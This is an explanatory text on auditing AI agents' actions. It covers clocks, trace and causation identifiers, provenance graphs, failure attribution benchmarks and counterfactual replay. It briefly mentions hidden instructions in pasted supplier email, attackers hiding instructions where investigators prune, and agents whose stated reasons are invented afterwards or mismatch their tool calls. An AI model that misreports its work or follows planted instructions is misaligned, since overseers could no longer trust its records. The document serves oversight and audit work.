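If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the events are concurrent. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous and may even be hours apart. The word means only that no chain of messages and local steps leads from one to the other, so no information could have passed between them. This makes happened-before a partial order, since it leaves some pairs of events unordered. (If *a* → *b* does hold, *a* could have influenced *b*, but it need not have.)

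Lamport also introduced a way to number events so that the numbers respect this order. Each process keeps a counter that starts at 0.

- Before each event, the process adds 1 to its counter and gives the event the new value.
- Each message carries the value of its sending event.
- On receiving a message, the process sets its counter to the larger of its own value and the message's value, and then adds 1. The result is the number of the receipt.

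If *a* → *b*, then *a* always has the smaller number, because the number rises with every local step and every message. But a smaller number for *a* does not imply that *a* → *b*, because a process that has done little has small numbers whatever the time of day.

Vector clocks, which Anderson's timeline dates to Mattern (1989), correct this. Each process keeps a list with one counter for every process in the system.

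- Before each event, the process adds 1 to its own entry and gives the event a copy of the whole list.
- Each message carries the list of its sending event.
- On receiving a message, the process takes the larger value for each entry and then adds 1 to its own entry.

Here *a* → *b* holds exactly when every entry in *a*'s list is less than or equal to the corresponding entry in *b*'s and at least one is smaller. If each list has an entry larger than the corresponding entry in the other, the events are concurrent.

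### A withdrawal, a refund and three processes

A permission service P, an agent A and a payment system B each start at zero. A supervisor withdraws the agent's permission at P, and P sends B a notice. Meanwhile, A reads a complaint and sends B a refund request. B receives the request and pays the refund before the notice arrives.

| Event | Lamport number | Vector (P, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| p1: supervisor withdraws the permission | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
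| p2: P sends the notice to B | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| a1: agent reads the complaint | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| a2: agent sends the refund request to B | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| b1: B receives the request and pays | 3 | (0, 2, 1) |
| b2: B receives the notice | 4 | (2, 2, 2) |

The withdrawal and the payment are concurrent, because the withdrawal's vector, (1, 0, 0), is larger in P's entry and the payment's, (0, 2, 1), is larger in the other two. B therefore could not have learned of the withdrawal from any recorded message before it paid. An auditor who read the events' numbers, 1 for the withdrawal and 3 for the payment, as a chronology would conclude without evidence that B paid after the withdrawal and ignored it. The vectors of a1 and b1, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1), do prove that the agent read the complaint before B paid.

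Lamport numbers can also tie, as p1 and a1 do here. Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as the alphabetical order of the processes, puts all the events in a single sequence, called a total order. Lamport used such an order to let processes take turns with a shared resource, where any order works if all the processes agree on it and it respects happened-before. An audit needs the real order, and a list sorted this way doesn't show which events are in a proven order and which are in an arbitrary one.

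Vector clocks do not replace timestamps either. They show that B could not have learned of the withdrawal from any message that carried a vector, which matters if the auditor is deciding whether B was at fault. If the supervisor telephoned the operator of the payment system, the two events would still look concurrent. Vector clocks also do not show whether the permission had already ended when B paid. If the company's rule is that a withdrawal takes effect immediately, the auditor needs the two time intervals, and if they overlap she cannot tell which event came first.

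Size is a practical problem for vector clocks, which have an entry for every process. A system whose agents start thousands of short-lived sub-agents would soon attach thousands of numbers to each message. The operator can drop the entries of finished processes, but may then be unable to order old events.

### Hybrid logical clocks

A hybrid logical clock produces timestamps that stay close to real time and never put a message's receipt before its sending. Each timestamp has two parts, a time *l* and a counter *c*.

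- For a local event or a sent message, the process sets *l* to the later of its old *l* and its machine's current clock reading. If *l* has not changed, it adds 1 to *c*, and otherwise it sets *c* to 0.
- For a received message, it sets *l* to the latest of three times: its old *l*, the message's *l* and its machine's clock reading. If the clock reading is later than both others, *c* becomes 0. Otherwise the process takes the *c* that belongs to the latest *l*, or the larger *c* if the two are tied, and adds 1.

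An auditor orders two timestamps by *l*, and by *c* only if the *l* values are equal. Suppose the agent's clock is 30 ms fast, and the agent sends a refund request when that clock reads 12:00:00.150 and *c* is 0. The request reaches the payment system when that machine's clock reads 12:00:00.130. Ordinary timestamps would put the request's arrival 20 ms before its sending. The hybrid clock gives the arrival the timestamp (12:00:00.150, 1), which comes just after the request's timestamp of (12:00:00.150, 0).

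Unlike a Lamport number, the hybrid timestamp includes an approximate time of day, so an auditor can look up everything from around noon. It also stays the same size however many processes there are. But it can't detect concurrency, and a smaller value does not necessarily mean that an event happened earlier. Its *l* may also come from another machine. If one machine's clock is an hour fast, its messages push the *l* of every process they reach an hour ahead, which is why some systems reject messages with timestamps too far in the future. The hybrid timestamp should therefore have its own field in the envelope, next to the source time with its bound.

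### Sequence numbers and time-ordered identifiers

Records from a single producer are much simpler to order. The producer numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the numbers give the order even if the clock jumps backwards or the records arrive out of order.

Sequence numbers also reveal gaps in the records, which neither timestamps nor logical clocks do reliably. If the store holds records 4101, 4102 and 4104 from the payment system, the auditor knows to ask for 4103, which may be late, lost or deleted. Some databases also skip a number when they cancel an operation, so the producer should either assign numbers in a way that leaves no gaps in normal use or write a record for each number it skips. It must also number the records before any sampling or filtering, because otherwise the dropped records would leave no gap in the numbers.

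Records missing from the end of a sequence leave no gap in the numbers, so an auditor who sees 4104 as the last number can't tell whether there was a 4105. A producer can write a short record every minute even when nothing has happened, so that the auditor can treat a longer silence as a warning. If a restart resets the counter, the producer should add a new run identifier to distinguish its new records from earlier ones with the same numbers. Numbers from different producers are unrelated, so record 4103 from the payment system may be older or newer than record 12 from the agent.

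Time-ordered identifiers are an alternative that combines identity and order in one field, but the order depends on the producer's clock. Version 7 of the UUID, a widely used format for unique identifiers, begins with the time in milliseconds and fills most of the rest with random digits. Sorting records by identifier therefore roughly sorts them by time of creation, which speeds up searches. If the payment system's clock is two seconds slow, its identifiers sort two seconds too early relative to those from other systems, and if the machine sets its clock back, new records can sort before old ones. The identifier also gives no bound on the clock's error, and it records when it was created rather than when the event happened. Because its random digits do not count upwards, a deleted record leaves no gap.

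## Links from one event to the events behind it

Clocks and sequence numbers can prove that a complaint reached an agent before the payment system paid a refund, but not whether the agent paid because of that complaint or another one that arrived the same morning. The happened-before order only narrows the possible causes to events that could have influenced the refund. To narrow them further, the auditor needs a record that identifies which event led to the refund, although that record can still be wrong about the real cause.

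### Correlation identifiers, causation identifiers and parent spans

Software commonly links records in three ways.

- A correlation identifier is a value shared by all records that belong to the same piece of work.
- A causation identifier names the event or events that directly triggered this one.
- A parent span identifier names the larger operation that this one ran inside.

Suppose an agent receives a complaint, looks up the order, requests a refund and emails the customer a confirmation without waiting for the payment. In the last column, e1 stands for the span covering the whole handling of the complaint.

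| Event | Correlation identifier | Causation identifier | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1: agent receives the complaint | R7 | none | none |
| e2: agent looks up the order | R7 | e1 | e1 |
| e3: agent requests a refund | R7 | e2 | e1 |
| e4: payment system pays | R7 | e3 | e3 |
| e5: agent emails a confirmation | R7 | e3 | e1 |

A search for R7 returns all five events but doesn't show which event led to which. If the auditor knows only that e1 came first, the other four could be arranged under it in 125 different trees. Reliable timestamps would reduce that to 24, because each event's parent would have to be an earlier event.

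The causation identifiers form a single tree in which e5 follows from e3, not e4, so a customer could receive a confirmation even if the payment failed. The parent spans form a different tree, in which the lookup, the refund request and the email are all children of e1. This tree shows that the payment ran inside the refund request, but it doesn't show that the lookup led to the request or what prompted the email.

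*About correlation ids* (Young, 2016) gives developers a rule for filling in a message's correlation and causation identifiers. Every message also has its own identifier. When a program responds to a message, it copies that message's correlation identifier into the response and enters that message's own identifier as the response's causation identifier.

An auditor can then follow the causation identifiers in either direction. Protean's *Following the Trail with Message Tracing*, part of a software framework's manual, describes an auditor who asks for every action triggered by a deposit of over $10,000. The deposit set off a compliance alert, which led to an investigation and then to a hold on the account. According to Protean's *message tracing*, the framework has one function that traces an event back to the original request and another that traces it forward to its effects.

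Developers disagree about which events should share a correlation identifier. In Protean, every event in the chain shares one. Another developer in Young's discussion assigns a new one whenever an event starts a new process, because the original client takes no part in that process. If the bank did this when the investigation began, a search for the deposit's identifier would miss both the investigation and the hold. The causation identifier of the investigation's first event would still point to the alert, so the auditor could use it to link the two sets of events.

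### An order with two causes

At 09:00 a warehouse system warns that printer paper is running low. At 11:30 a manager, who hasn't seen the warning, approves the week's purchases. The purchasing agent was waiting for both and orders paper at 11:31.

Many systems can record only one cause for each event. In the programming library automata, for example, the function that derives a new event from an earlier one takes a single parent. If the order's record lists only the alert, the agent seems to have spent money without approval. If it lists only the approval, the auditor can't see why the agent bought paper, and the manager may have to explain a purchase she knew nothing about.

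A list of causes keeps both (the field names are invented).

```json
"causes": [
  {
    "source": "https://shop.example.com/warehouse",
    "id": "7731",
    "role": "trigger"
  },
  {
    "source": "https://shop.example.com/approvals",
    "id": "212",
    "role": "approval"
  }
]
```

Each entry identifies a record by its `source` and `id` together. When events can have several parents, the links form a directed acyclic graph, in which every link has a direction and no path leads back to its starting point. An event cannot be its own ancestor, so a loop means that at least one link is wrong.

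The two causes also belong to different pieces of work, so it's unclear which correlation identifier the order should copy. A participant in the forum thread *causation or correlation id?* raises the same question about messages that belong to more than one process. The simplest solution is to give the order a new correlation identifier and use its list of causes to link it to both pieces of work.

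Tracing systems have an equivalent, called span links. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* says that a span has only one parent but can also link to any number of related spans, in the same trace or in others. For example, an operation that processes a batch of requests can link to the span behind each request. If an operation gathers the results of several parallel operations, OpenTelemetry recommends that its span link to theirs and have no parent, because a parent span usually lasts until its children have finished. The paper order would link to the span of the alert and the span of the approval. An auditor's software must follow links as well as parents, or it will show the order as an isolated event.

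Cratis' *Correlation, identity, and causation* describes a different design in which every event carries the whole chain of operations, from the original action to the command that produced the event. An auditor can read this chain even if the record of a middle step is missing, but the records are larger, and a simple chain still cannot record a second parent.

### How W3C Trace Context passes identifiers on

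A program can record its caller's identifier only if the caller sends it. *Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, defines a line called `traceparent` that callers send with each web request. One example value, `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`, has four parts separated by hyphens.

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Version of the format |
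| `trace-id` | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The whole trace |
| `parent-id` | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's current operation |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded its part |

Suppose an agent sends a refund request to a payment system, which then calls a bank.

1. The agent's program has received no `traceparent`, so it creates a new `trace-id` and an identifier for its own operation. It sends both to the payment system.
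2. The payment system stores the `parent-id` it receives as the parent of its own span.
3. Before it calls the bank, the payment system keeps the `trace-id` but replaces the `parent-id` with the identifier of its own operation. It may also change the flag.
4. The bank stores the payment system's operation as the parent of its span.

Each request therefore identifies the trace and the immediate caller, but not earlier steps. If the payment system loses its record, the bank's record has a parent that the auditor can't find. She can tell that the bank's work belongs to the trace, but not how it connects to the agent's. The standard also lets a program that collects no traces forward `traceparent` unchanged. If the payment system did this, the bank would record the agent's operation as its parent, and the tree would look complete even though the payment system was missing from it.

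A program may also start a new trace because it cannot read the value it received or does not trust the sender. Outsiders can send any `trace-id`, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge identical ones and make the data unusable. When a trace arrives from another organisation, the receiving program should therefore create its own `trace-id` and link the new trace to the old one.

### Why sampled traces cannot serve as an audit record

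The last part of `traceparent` contains the sampled flag. A caller sets it to 1 if it has probably recorded its part of the trace, and the next program should then record its own part. W3C treats the flag only as a recommendation, because the caller may be faulty or malicious and the next program may be under too much load to record everything. A trace may therefore have gaps even if the flag is set to 1 at every step.

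The gaps are worst when each program chooses independently which requests to keep. If five programs each keep a random 10%, only one in 100,000 five-step chains is complete. OpenTelemetry describes a common remedy called head sampling, in which every program bases the choice on the `trace-id`, so they all keep the same traces. However, the programs make this choice at the start of the trace, before anyone can know that it will end in a suspicious refund.

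With tail sampling, the software waits until it has most or all of a trace's spans before deciding whether to keep the trace, so an operator could have it keep every trace that includes a refund. But the software has to hold all the spans until then, and if it can't keep up, it may fall back on a simpler method, which would make the traces least reliable when the system is busiest.

Audit records therefore need a separate path. ApeiroRA's *Audit Logging*, from a project to add audit logs to OpenTelemetry, says that software providers must guarantee the completeness of such logs. The program should write an audit record whether or not the sampled flag is set, and copy the `trace-id` and span identifier into it so that an auditor can also consult the trace if it still exists. OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* describes a compatible change, in which events will become log records,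 connected to traces by shared identifiers, instead of parts of a span. The causation identifiers in an audit record should name other audit records, because a link to a span breaks if the sampler drops that span.

### Data between the events: W3C PROV

An agent can also influence a later event by writing a file that another program reads, without sending that program a message. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes provenance, the history of how something came about, in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a file, and an activity is something that happens over time, such as editing the file. PROV uses "agent" for anyone or anything with some responsibility for what happened, including people, companies and ordinary programs.

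Four of its relations matter most for an audit.

| Relation | Connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | Activity to entity | The ordering decision used stock report 14 |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | Entity to activity | Purchase order 88 came from the ordering decision |
| `wasInformedBy` | Activity to activity | The budget check used purchase order 88, which the ordering decision produced |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | Agent to agent | The purchasing agent acted for the manager |

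The `wasInformedBy` relation is shorthand for a `wasGeneratedBy` relation and a `used` relation that share an entity. An auditor can use it to rebuild the order of steps, but not to identify what passed between them. If stock report 14 turns out to be wrong, the auditor needs the `used` relations to find every decision that relied on it. Even a `used` relation proves only that an activity began to use the report. PROV-DM gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas.

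*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents that run on language models. It adds AI agents as a special kind of PROV agent, and tool executions and model calls as kinds of activity. Each model call is linked to the prompt, model and settings it used and to the response it generated. If a tool relied on the call, a `wasInformedBy` relation connects them. The same graph includes ordinary steps such as simulations, so an auditor can trace a result back to a prompt without switching logs.

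One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer, sensors send data to a simulation, which predicts the effects of several possible settings, and another program scores them. The agent then prompts GPT-4o, a language model, to choose. Each choice feeds into the next one, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the print. Investigators can use the graph to find, for example, the sensor data behind a choice, the prompt and response, and the later layers that a bad choice affected.

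The evidence is preliminary because the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development, and Souza and colleagues demonstrated the queries on a workflow that mimics the real one. Their software stores only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the model allows version information. The model connects people and organisations to a whole campaign of work, so an auditor would still need `actedOnBehalfOf` to find out who a particular agent acted for.

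### Where chains break

Queues break the chain between events because the consumer opens a span when it starts waiting, before it has a message. It must set that span's parent then, when the producer can't yet be identified. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for CloudEvents Spans* shows that this produces two unconnected traces and proposes a fix, which is still experimental. The producer puts its trace identifiers into the event when creating it, and nobody may change them afterwards. When the consumer processes the event, it opens a second span and links that span to those identifiers.

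Retries can make one action look like two, or hide an attempt if the store discards the second record as a copy. If an agent requests a €240 refund, receives no answer and sends the request again, each attempt should have its own event identifier and attempt number. All attempts should share an operation identifier, which the payment system can also use to avoid paying twice. If the agent instead responds to an error by requesting a different amount, that request is a new operation, and its record should list the error message as a cause.

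When a person copies text, the copy carries no identifier linking it to its source. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a supplier's email into a chat with the agent, the log lists her as the paragraph's author, even if it contains a hidden instruction. The best fix is to let her attach the email, so that the record can include its identifier. Otherwise, the system can store a hash of every paragraph that enters the company and check pasted text against those hashes. This method fails if a single character has changed, and a looser comparison will find false matches, so the record should mark links found by matching text as inferred.

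A summary can omit the reason for a decision. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software often replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Suppose a manager wrote, "Order only from supplier A until June", but the summary of her 50 messages reduces this to a preference for supplier A. The agent then orders from supplier B. An auditor who compares the order with the original message will think that the agent broke a rule, but the agent only had the summary. The system should record the summary as an event, with the 50 messages as its causes, and keep both the messages and the exact text of the summary. It should also list the summary as a cause of every later decision that relies on it.

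An agent's memory can cause a similar break in the links between events, over a longer period. On 3 March a customer tells an agent that his company may get refunds without sending photos, and the agent saves this as a note. On 14 April the agent reads the note in a new conversation and pays a refund without a photo. The April trace starts with that day's request, so it doesn't include the March conversation. To connect the two, the note must carry the identifier of the event that created it, each reading of the note must be recorded with the note's identifier and version, and the refund record must list that reading as a cause. The operator must also keep the March records for as long as the note can influence decisions. If the store deletes records after 30 days, the March records will be gone before the April refund.

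Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, put memory entries, retrieved documents and tool outputs into a graph of where information came from, separate from the graph of who passed authority to whom. In the refund example, the customer's claim belongs only in the first graph, because he had no authority to change the shop's rules. An auditor who merged the two graphs might mistake his claim for a permission.

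### Dependency explosion

Recording every link can leave an auditor with too many events to review. Suppose an agent reads 40 documents before it makes a decision, and each document is the result of 25 earlier writes. The documents are one hop back from the decision, and the 40 × 25 = 1,000 writes are two hops back. An auditor who spends a minute on each write needs almost 17 hours. If each write came from another step that also read 40 documents with 25 writes each, there are a million writes four hops back, unless some of them are the same. This growth is known as dependency explosion. It is slower for the 3D printer, where the choice for layer 1,000 has 999 earlier choices among its ancestors.

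*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) describes a tool for finding out how an intruder entered a computer. The tool starts from a suspicious file or program and searches the operating system's log backwards for anything that could have affected it. It ignores changes that came too late to matter, such as a write to a file after the program had read it. It can also leave out files that many programs use routinely and files that nobody changed during the period searched. If there are several suspicious files, the investigator can keep only what could have affected all of them.

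Programs that run for a long time need a different method. A browser that has been open all week has loaded thousands of pages, and any file it saves appears to depend on all of them. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) divides such a program's run into small units, each roughly one pass through its main loop. A saved file is then linked only to what its own unit read and to the units that passed data to it. *Towards a Timely Causality Analysis for Enterprise Security* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reorders the search to show the investigator rare events before common ones.

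An operator can make similar cuts for an agent by recording smaller pieces, such as passages instead of whole documents. If only six passages from the 40 documents entered the model's prompt, and each resulted from two writes, the auditor has 12 writes to check instead of 1,000. Starting a new conversation for each customer also limits a decision's possible ancestors, as the division into units does. If an agent serves 200 customers in one conversation, every customer's messages are possible ancestors of all its later decisions.

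Pruning can also remove the event the auditor needs to find. An intruder who knows that investigators skip a routine file can hide an instruction in it. Similarly, a passage that was left out of the final prompt may have shaped an earlier summary that was included. The auditor's software should therefore apply the pruning rules only when it displays the graph and leave the stored records intact, so that the auditor can drop a rule and search again.

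## What recorded links do and do not prove about causes

An auditor may trace a €240 refund back to a customer's complaint through complete and accurate links and still not know whether the agent would have paid without the complaint. This matters if the company wants to prevent such refunds, because blocking the complaint won't stop a refund the agent would have paid anyway.

### Four claims about two events

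"A led to B" can mean any of four things, and the envelope supports them unequally.

| Claim | What supports it in the envelope | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A came before B | Source times with error bounds, or sequence numbers from a single producer | Whether anything passed from A to B |
| A could have influenced B | Vector clocks, or an unbroken chain of recorded messages and reads | Whether A made any difference |
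| A triggered B | Causation identifier | Whether something else would have triggered B |
| B would not have happened without A | Nothing | |

The last claim is about a run without A, which never took place. A log records only runs that did, and adding fields to it can't change that. The auditor has to find out how the system would have behaved without A, which she can do for a conventional service by reading the source code. If the code allows payment only when a complaint includes a photo, the code and the record together prove that the shop would not have paid without the photo.

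Whether an event triggered an action is a separate question from whether the action would have happened without it. If a supervisor raised the agent's limit from €200 to €500 in January, the €240 refund in March depended on her decision, but the decision didn't trigger it. A complaint can trigger a refund without being necessary for it, if a second complaint would have triggered the same refund an hour later.

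### Two inputs that would each have sufficed

The usual test for the last claim, which lawyers call the "but-for" test, is whether B would have happened without A. The test fails when two causes are present and each was enough on its own. Suppose the shop's program pays a refund if the customer sends a photo of the damage or the courier reports it, and both happen. If either one had been missing, the shop would still have paid, so by the but-for test neither caused the refund.

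Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, gave a more careful definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. They describe the situation with variables and equations, here

refund = photo or courier's report.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the test. A set of facts X is an actual cause of B if it meets three conditions:

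1. X and B both happened.
2. There are other facts, possibly none, such that B would not have happened if X had been different and those facts had stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of X meets condition 2.

The photo alone fails condition 2, because without it the courier's report still leads to a refund, whichever other facts are held fixed. The photo and the report together pass, so the pair is the cause and each document is part of it. The 2005 definition also lets the tester suppose, within limits, that other facts were different. If she supposes that the courier sent no report, the photo counts as a cause by itself. An auditor can avoid choosing between the definitions by writing that either document would have been enough for the refund.

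Condition 2 is most useful when one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. A customer complains at 10:15 and the agent refunds the order. At 10:40 her husband complains about the same order, and the agent closes his complaint because the shop has already refunded it. Without the first complaint, the agent would have refunded the order at 10:40, so the but-for test again fails to identify the first complaint as a cause. But the agent did not issue a refund in response to the second complaint. If the auditor holds that fact fixed and removes the first complaint, there is no refund, so the first complaint is a cause. The auditor knows which fact to hold fixed from the refund's causation identifier.

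This result depends on which variables she chooses, a common objection to the whole approach. If she leaves out how the agent responded to the second complaint, the model looks just like the one with the photo and the courier, and the first complaint is only part of a cause.

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, objected that two situations can have the same equations although people judge their causes differently. Suppose a filter that removes hidden instructions from incoming email processes an email that contains none, and the agent behaves properly. The agent behaves properly if the filter ran or the email was harmless, and both were true, so the equation has the same form as the refund's. Yet most people would say that the filter contributed nothing in this case. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, respond by ranking alternatives from most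 to least normal. A hidden attack is abnormal, so a test that requires imagining one counts for less. But two auditors with different ideas of what is normal can then reach different verdicts from the same records.

### An alert that never fired

Suppose a company's rule says its software must alert a supervisor to any refund above €500. The agent pays a €900 refund and no alert appears. If the supervisor would have stopped the payment, the missing alert passes the but-for test, but so do the finance director's failure to telephone at the right moment and the absence of a power cut. Considering what normally should have happened helps distinguish the missing alert from the other two. An auditor can base that judgement on the company's rule, which required an alert but not a phone call, instead of on her own sense of what is normal.

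An alert that never fired has no record, so a causation identifier can't point to it. The log should therefore contain the version of the alert rule in force and a record of every check, including checks that found nothing. If the log contains a record that the alert program checked the €900 refund and raised no alert, the rule or the program was faulty. If there is no such record, the program was probably not running or never received the refund. The auditor can also apply the stored rule to the refund to see whether it should have produced an alert.

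She still has to estimate what the supervisor would have done. If the supervisor dismissed 19 of the last 20 alerts without opening them, another alert would probably have made no difference.

### Why an agent's actions have so many candidate causes

A language model computes its next action from its whole prompt, which contains its instructions, the conversation, the tool results and its own earlier output. Any of this text could have influenced the action, so the second claim is true of every passage and doesn't help the auditor find the ones that did. The causation identifier is also less informative than for a conventional service. The program around the model typically records the latest message there, because that message started the model call, even if a sentence from three weeks earlier determined the action.

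No one can write an equation for the model as they can for the refund rule, so the auditor would have to test each passage in the prompt by removing it. A prompt with 40 passages would need 40 tests. If either of two passages was enough to produce the decision, removing one at a time wouldn't change it, so she would also have to test the 780 pairs. Testing every combination would take about a trillion tests.

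### Finding the decisive step by reading the log

It takes much less work to have a person or another model read the log and decide where the run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested models on this task in 2025 using Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method tested named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

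*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since achieved much higher accuracy, identifying the responsible agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the responsible step in 52.7%. Its software first maps which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent fetched a table of films at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The software identified step 16 as the step responsible, as the annotators had. The same language model found the right step in only 17.9% of runs when it was given the whole log and prompted directly for the answer.

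These are the developers' own results, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the dataset. The part with long logs, which average 29 steps, is harder than the part with short logs, which average 9. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted recent commercial models directly, and the best step accuracy was 52.4% on the short logs and 39.3% on the long ones. Their percentages for the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 long logs.

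Much higher figures come from runs in which researchers planted the error. *Who&When Pro*, a larger successor, contains 12,326 such runs. Its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run and then injected one error, and according to *ReCast* (2026) they kept the result only if the run then failed. The decisive step is therefore known from an experiment rather than someone's judgement. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 90.9% of the text runs. But the same method found it in only 27.1% of 218 failures that agents had produced without an injected error, taken from the dataset in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). These runs average about 27 steps, compared with 6, which explains some of the drop.

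Planted errors can also be easy to find without comparing steps. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*. A simple classifier that read the reasoning of one step at a time, and so could not compare steps, found the error in 95% of runs from one system and 100% from the other. In the second system, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the injected error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 runs. Duan and colleagues' method also scores each record separately by its words and characters, so its 90.9% is not evidence that it compared one step with another. An auditor should expect accuracy closer to the figures for natural failures.

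Even a perfect score on Who&When would mean only that a model's answers match the annotators' labels, and the annotators did not rerun the failed runs with the labeled step corrected. The definition also assumes that there is a single decisive step. If a run contains two errors that would each have ruined it, correcting one still leaves a failure, so neither is decisive. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labeling a finished log cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They want anyone who attributes a failure to an agent's history to change that history and run the agent again.

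### Replay with one input changed

In such a replay, the auditor restores the system to its state just before the action, changes one input and lets the same agent continue. To make this possible, the company has to have stored:

- the exact model version and its settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are
- the complete prompt in its original order, with a label for the source of each passage
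- every tool result, including errors
- the state and version of the software around the model.

Changing a claim's source label can change how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model's rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

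It is easy to miss part of the software's state when saving it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and ran a fixed program from there. The saved and restored states had identical hashes, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 continuations matched the original. Comparing restored copies would not have revealed the problem, because five copies always agreed with one another. The final outcome was the same in every case, and no language model took part, so the experiment shows only that matching hashes do not guarantee a faithful replay.

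One replay proves little because the model behaves randomly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents paid refunds and answered customers. They took 62 failed runs, restored each to the moment before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also repeated the agent's original action five times from the same point. When they chose the step at random and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Someone who changed an input and saw one replay succeed would therefore often be wrong to credit the change.

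In one of these runs, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven of the 13 models that examined the failure proposed a new email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one success with the original email. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of the five continuations with that change succeeded, but three did when the agent repeated its own refund, so this correction apparently made things worse. Over all 62 failures, the best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo.

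Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can work even if it isn't made at the step where the failure began. For example, a correct email at the end can fix a run that went wrong much earlier. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked only eighth at repairing the failures.

Repeated replays can give an auditor a range for the chance that a particular refund depended on the complaint. Suppose she runs the agent 100 times with the complaint and 100 times without it, and it pays in 90 of the runs with the complaint and 15 of the runs without it. At most 15 of the 90 payments would have happened anyway, so at least 75, or 83%, depended on the complaint. But 10 of the 15 payments made without the complaint could be ones the agent would have refused with it. Then only 5 of the 90 would have happened anyway, and 94% depended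 on the complaint. Leaving aside sampling error, the chance that this refund depended on the complaint is between 83% and 94%. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) derives bounds of this kind. More replays reduce the sampling error, but they don't close the gap between the two bounds.

The auditor also needs to define "without the complaint." If she deletes the whole message, the agent has nothing to respond to. She could instead remove only the sentence about damage, or replace it with neutral text of the same length, and each version tests a different claim. The edited history must also match the records in the rest of the system. If she deletes an earlier refund from the conversation but the payment system still lists it, the agent is in a situation that could never have occurred.

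In practice, outside systems limit replay most. A provider may have withdrawn the model version by the time of the audit, and hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even with randomness turned off. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes "mock replay", which runs a different model or prompt on the recorded tool results without touching a live system. This works as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. If the change leads it to look up an order that it didn't look up in March, there is no recorded result. Querying the live system instead would return October's data, and calling a live payment tool might pay a real refund. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem because their whole shop was a simulation that they could restore exactly. A company could build a similar copy of its own systems, but it couldn't copy its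 bank's or its customers' systems.

### Identical calls for different reasons

Vispute and Kadam also argue that an auditor cannot in general recover an agent's intent from its saved state. In their example, an agent investigates a database that refuses connections, and its second step is to check the listener, the program that accepts connections. In one run it does this because it plans to check each layer of the system in turn, and in another because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message, which point to the listener. The tool calls and saved state at that step are identical in both runs. The difference may matter little for a database, but if a bank's agent refuses a loan, the auditor needs to know whether it did so because of the applicant's income or surname.

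They don't claim that recovering the intent is logically impossible. Their definition of saved state includes the full text of every model response, so two runs can have identical states only if the agent did not write down its reason in either. If the agent did write down its reason, the auditor can read it. Vispute and Kadam object that such text varies in form from run to run and that the agent may have made up the reason afterwards. They want the agent to record what it intends, observes and concludes in fixed fields at each step.

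Fixed fields give stated reasons a consistent form, so an auditor could search thousands of runs for the same reason, but they don't make the reasons more reliable. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent itself supplies the content, and that it may write a coherent story unrelated to how it decided, or plausible but empty phrases. They reply that doctors' case notes are also self-reported and still useful, and that an auditor can compare the stated reasons with the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call named Ashburn, a mismatch that a separate capture of the calls would reveal.

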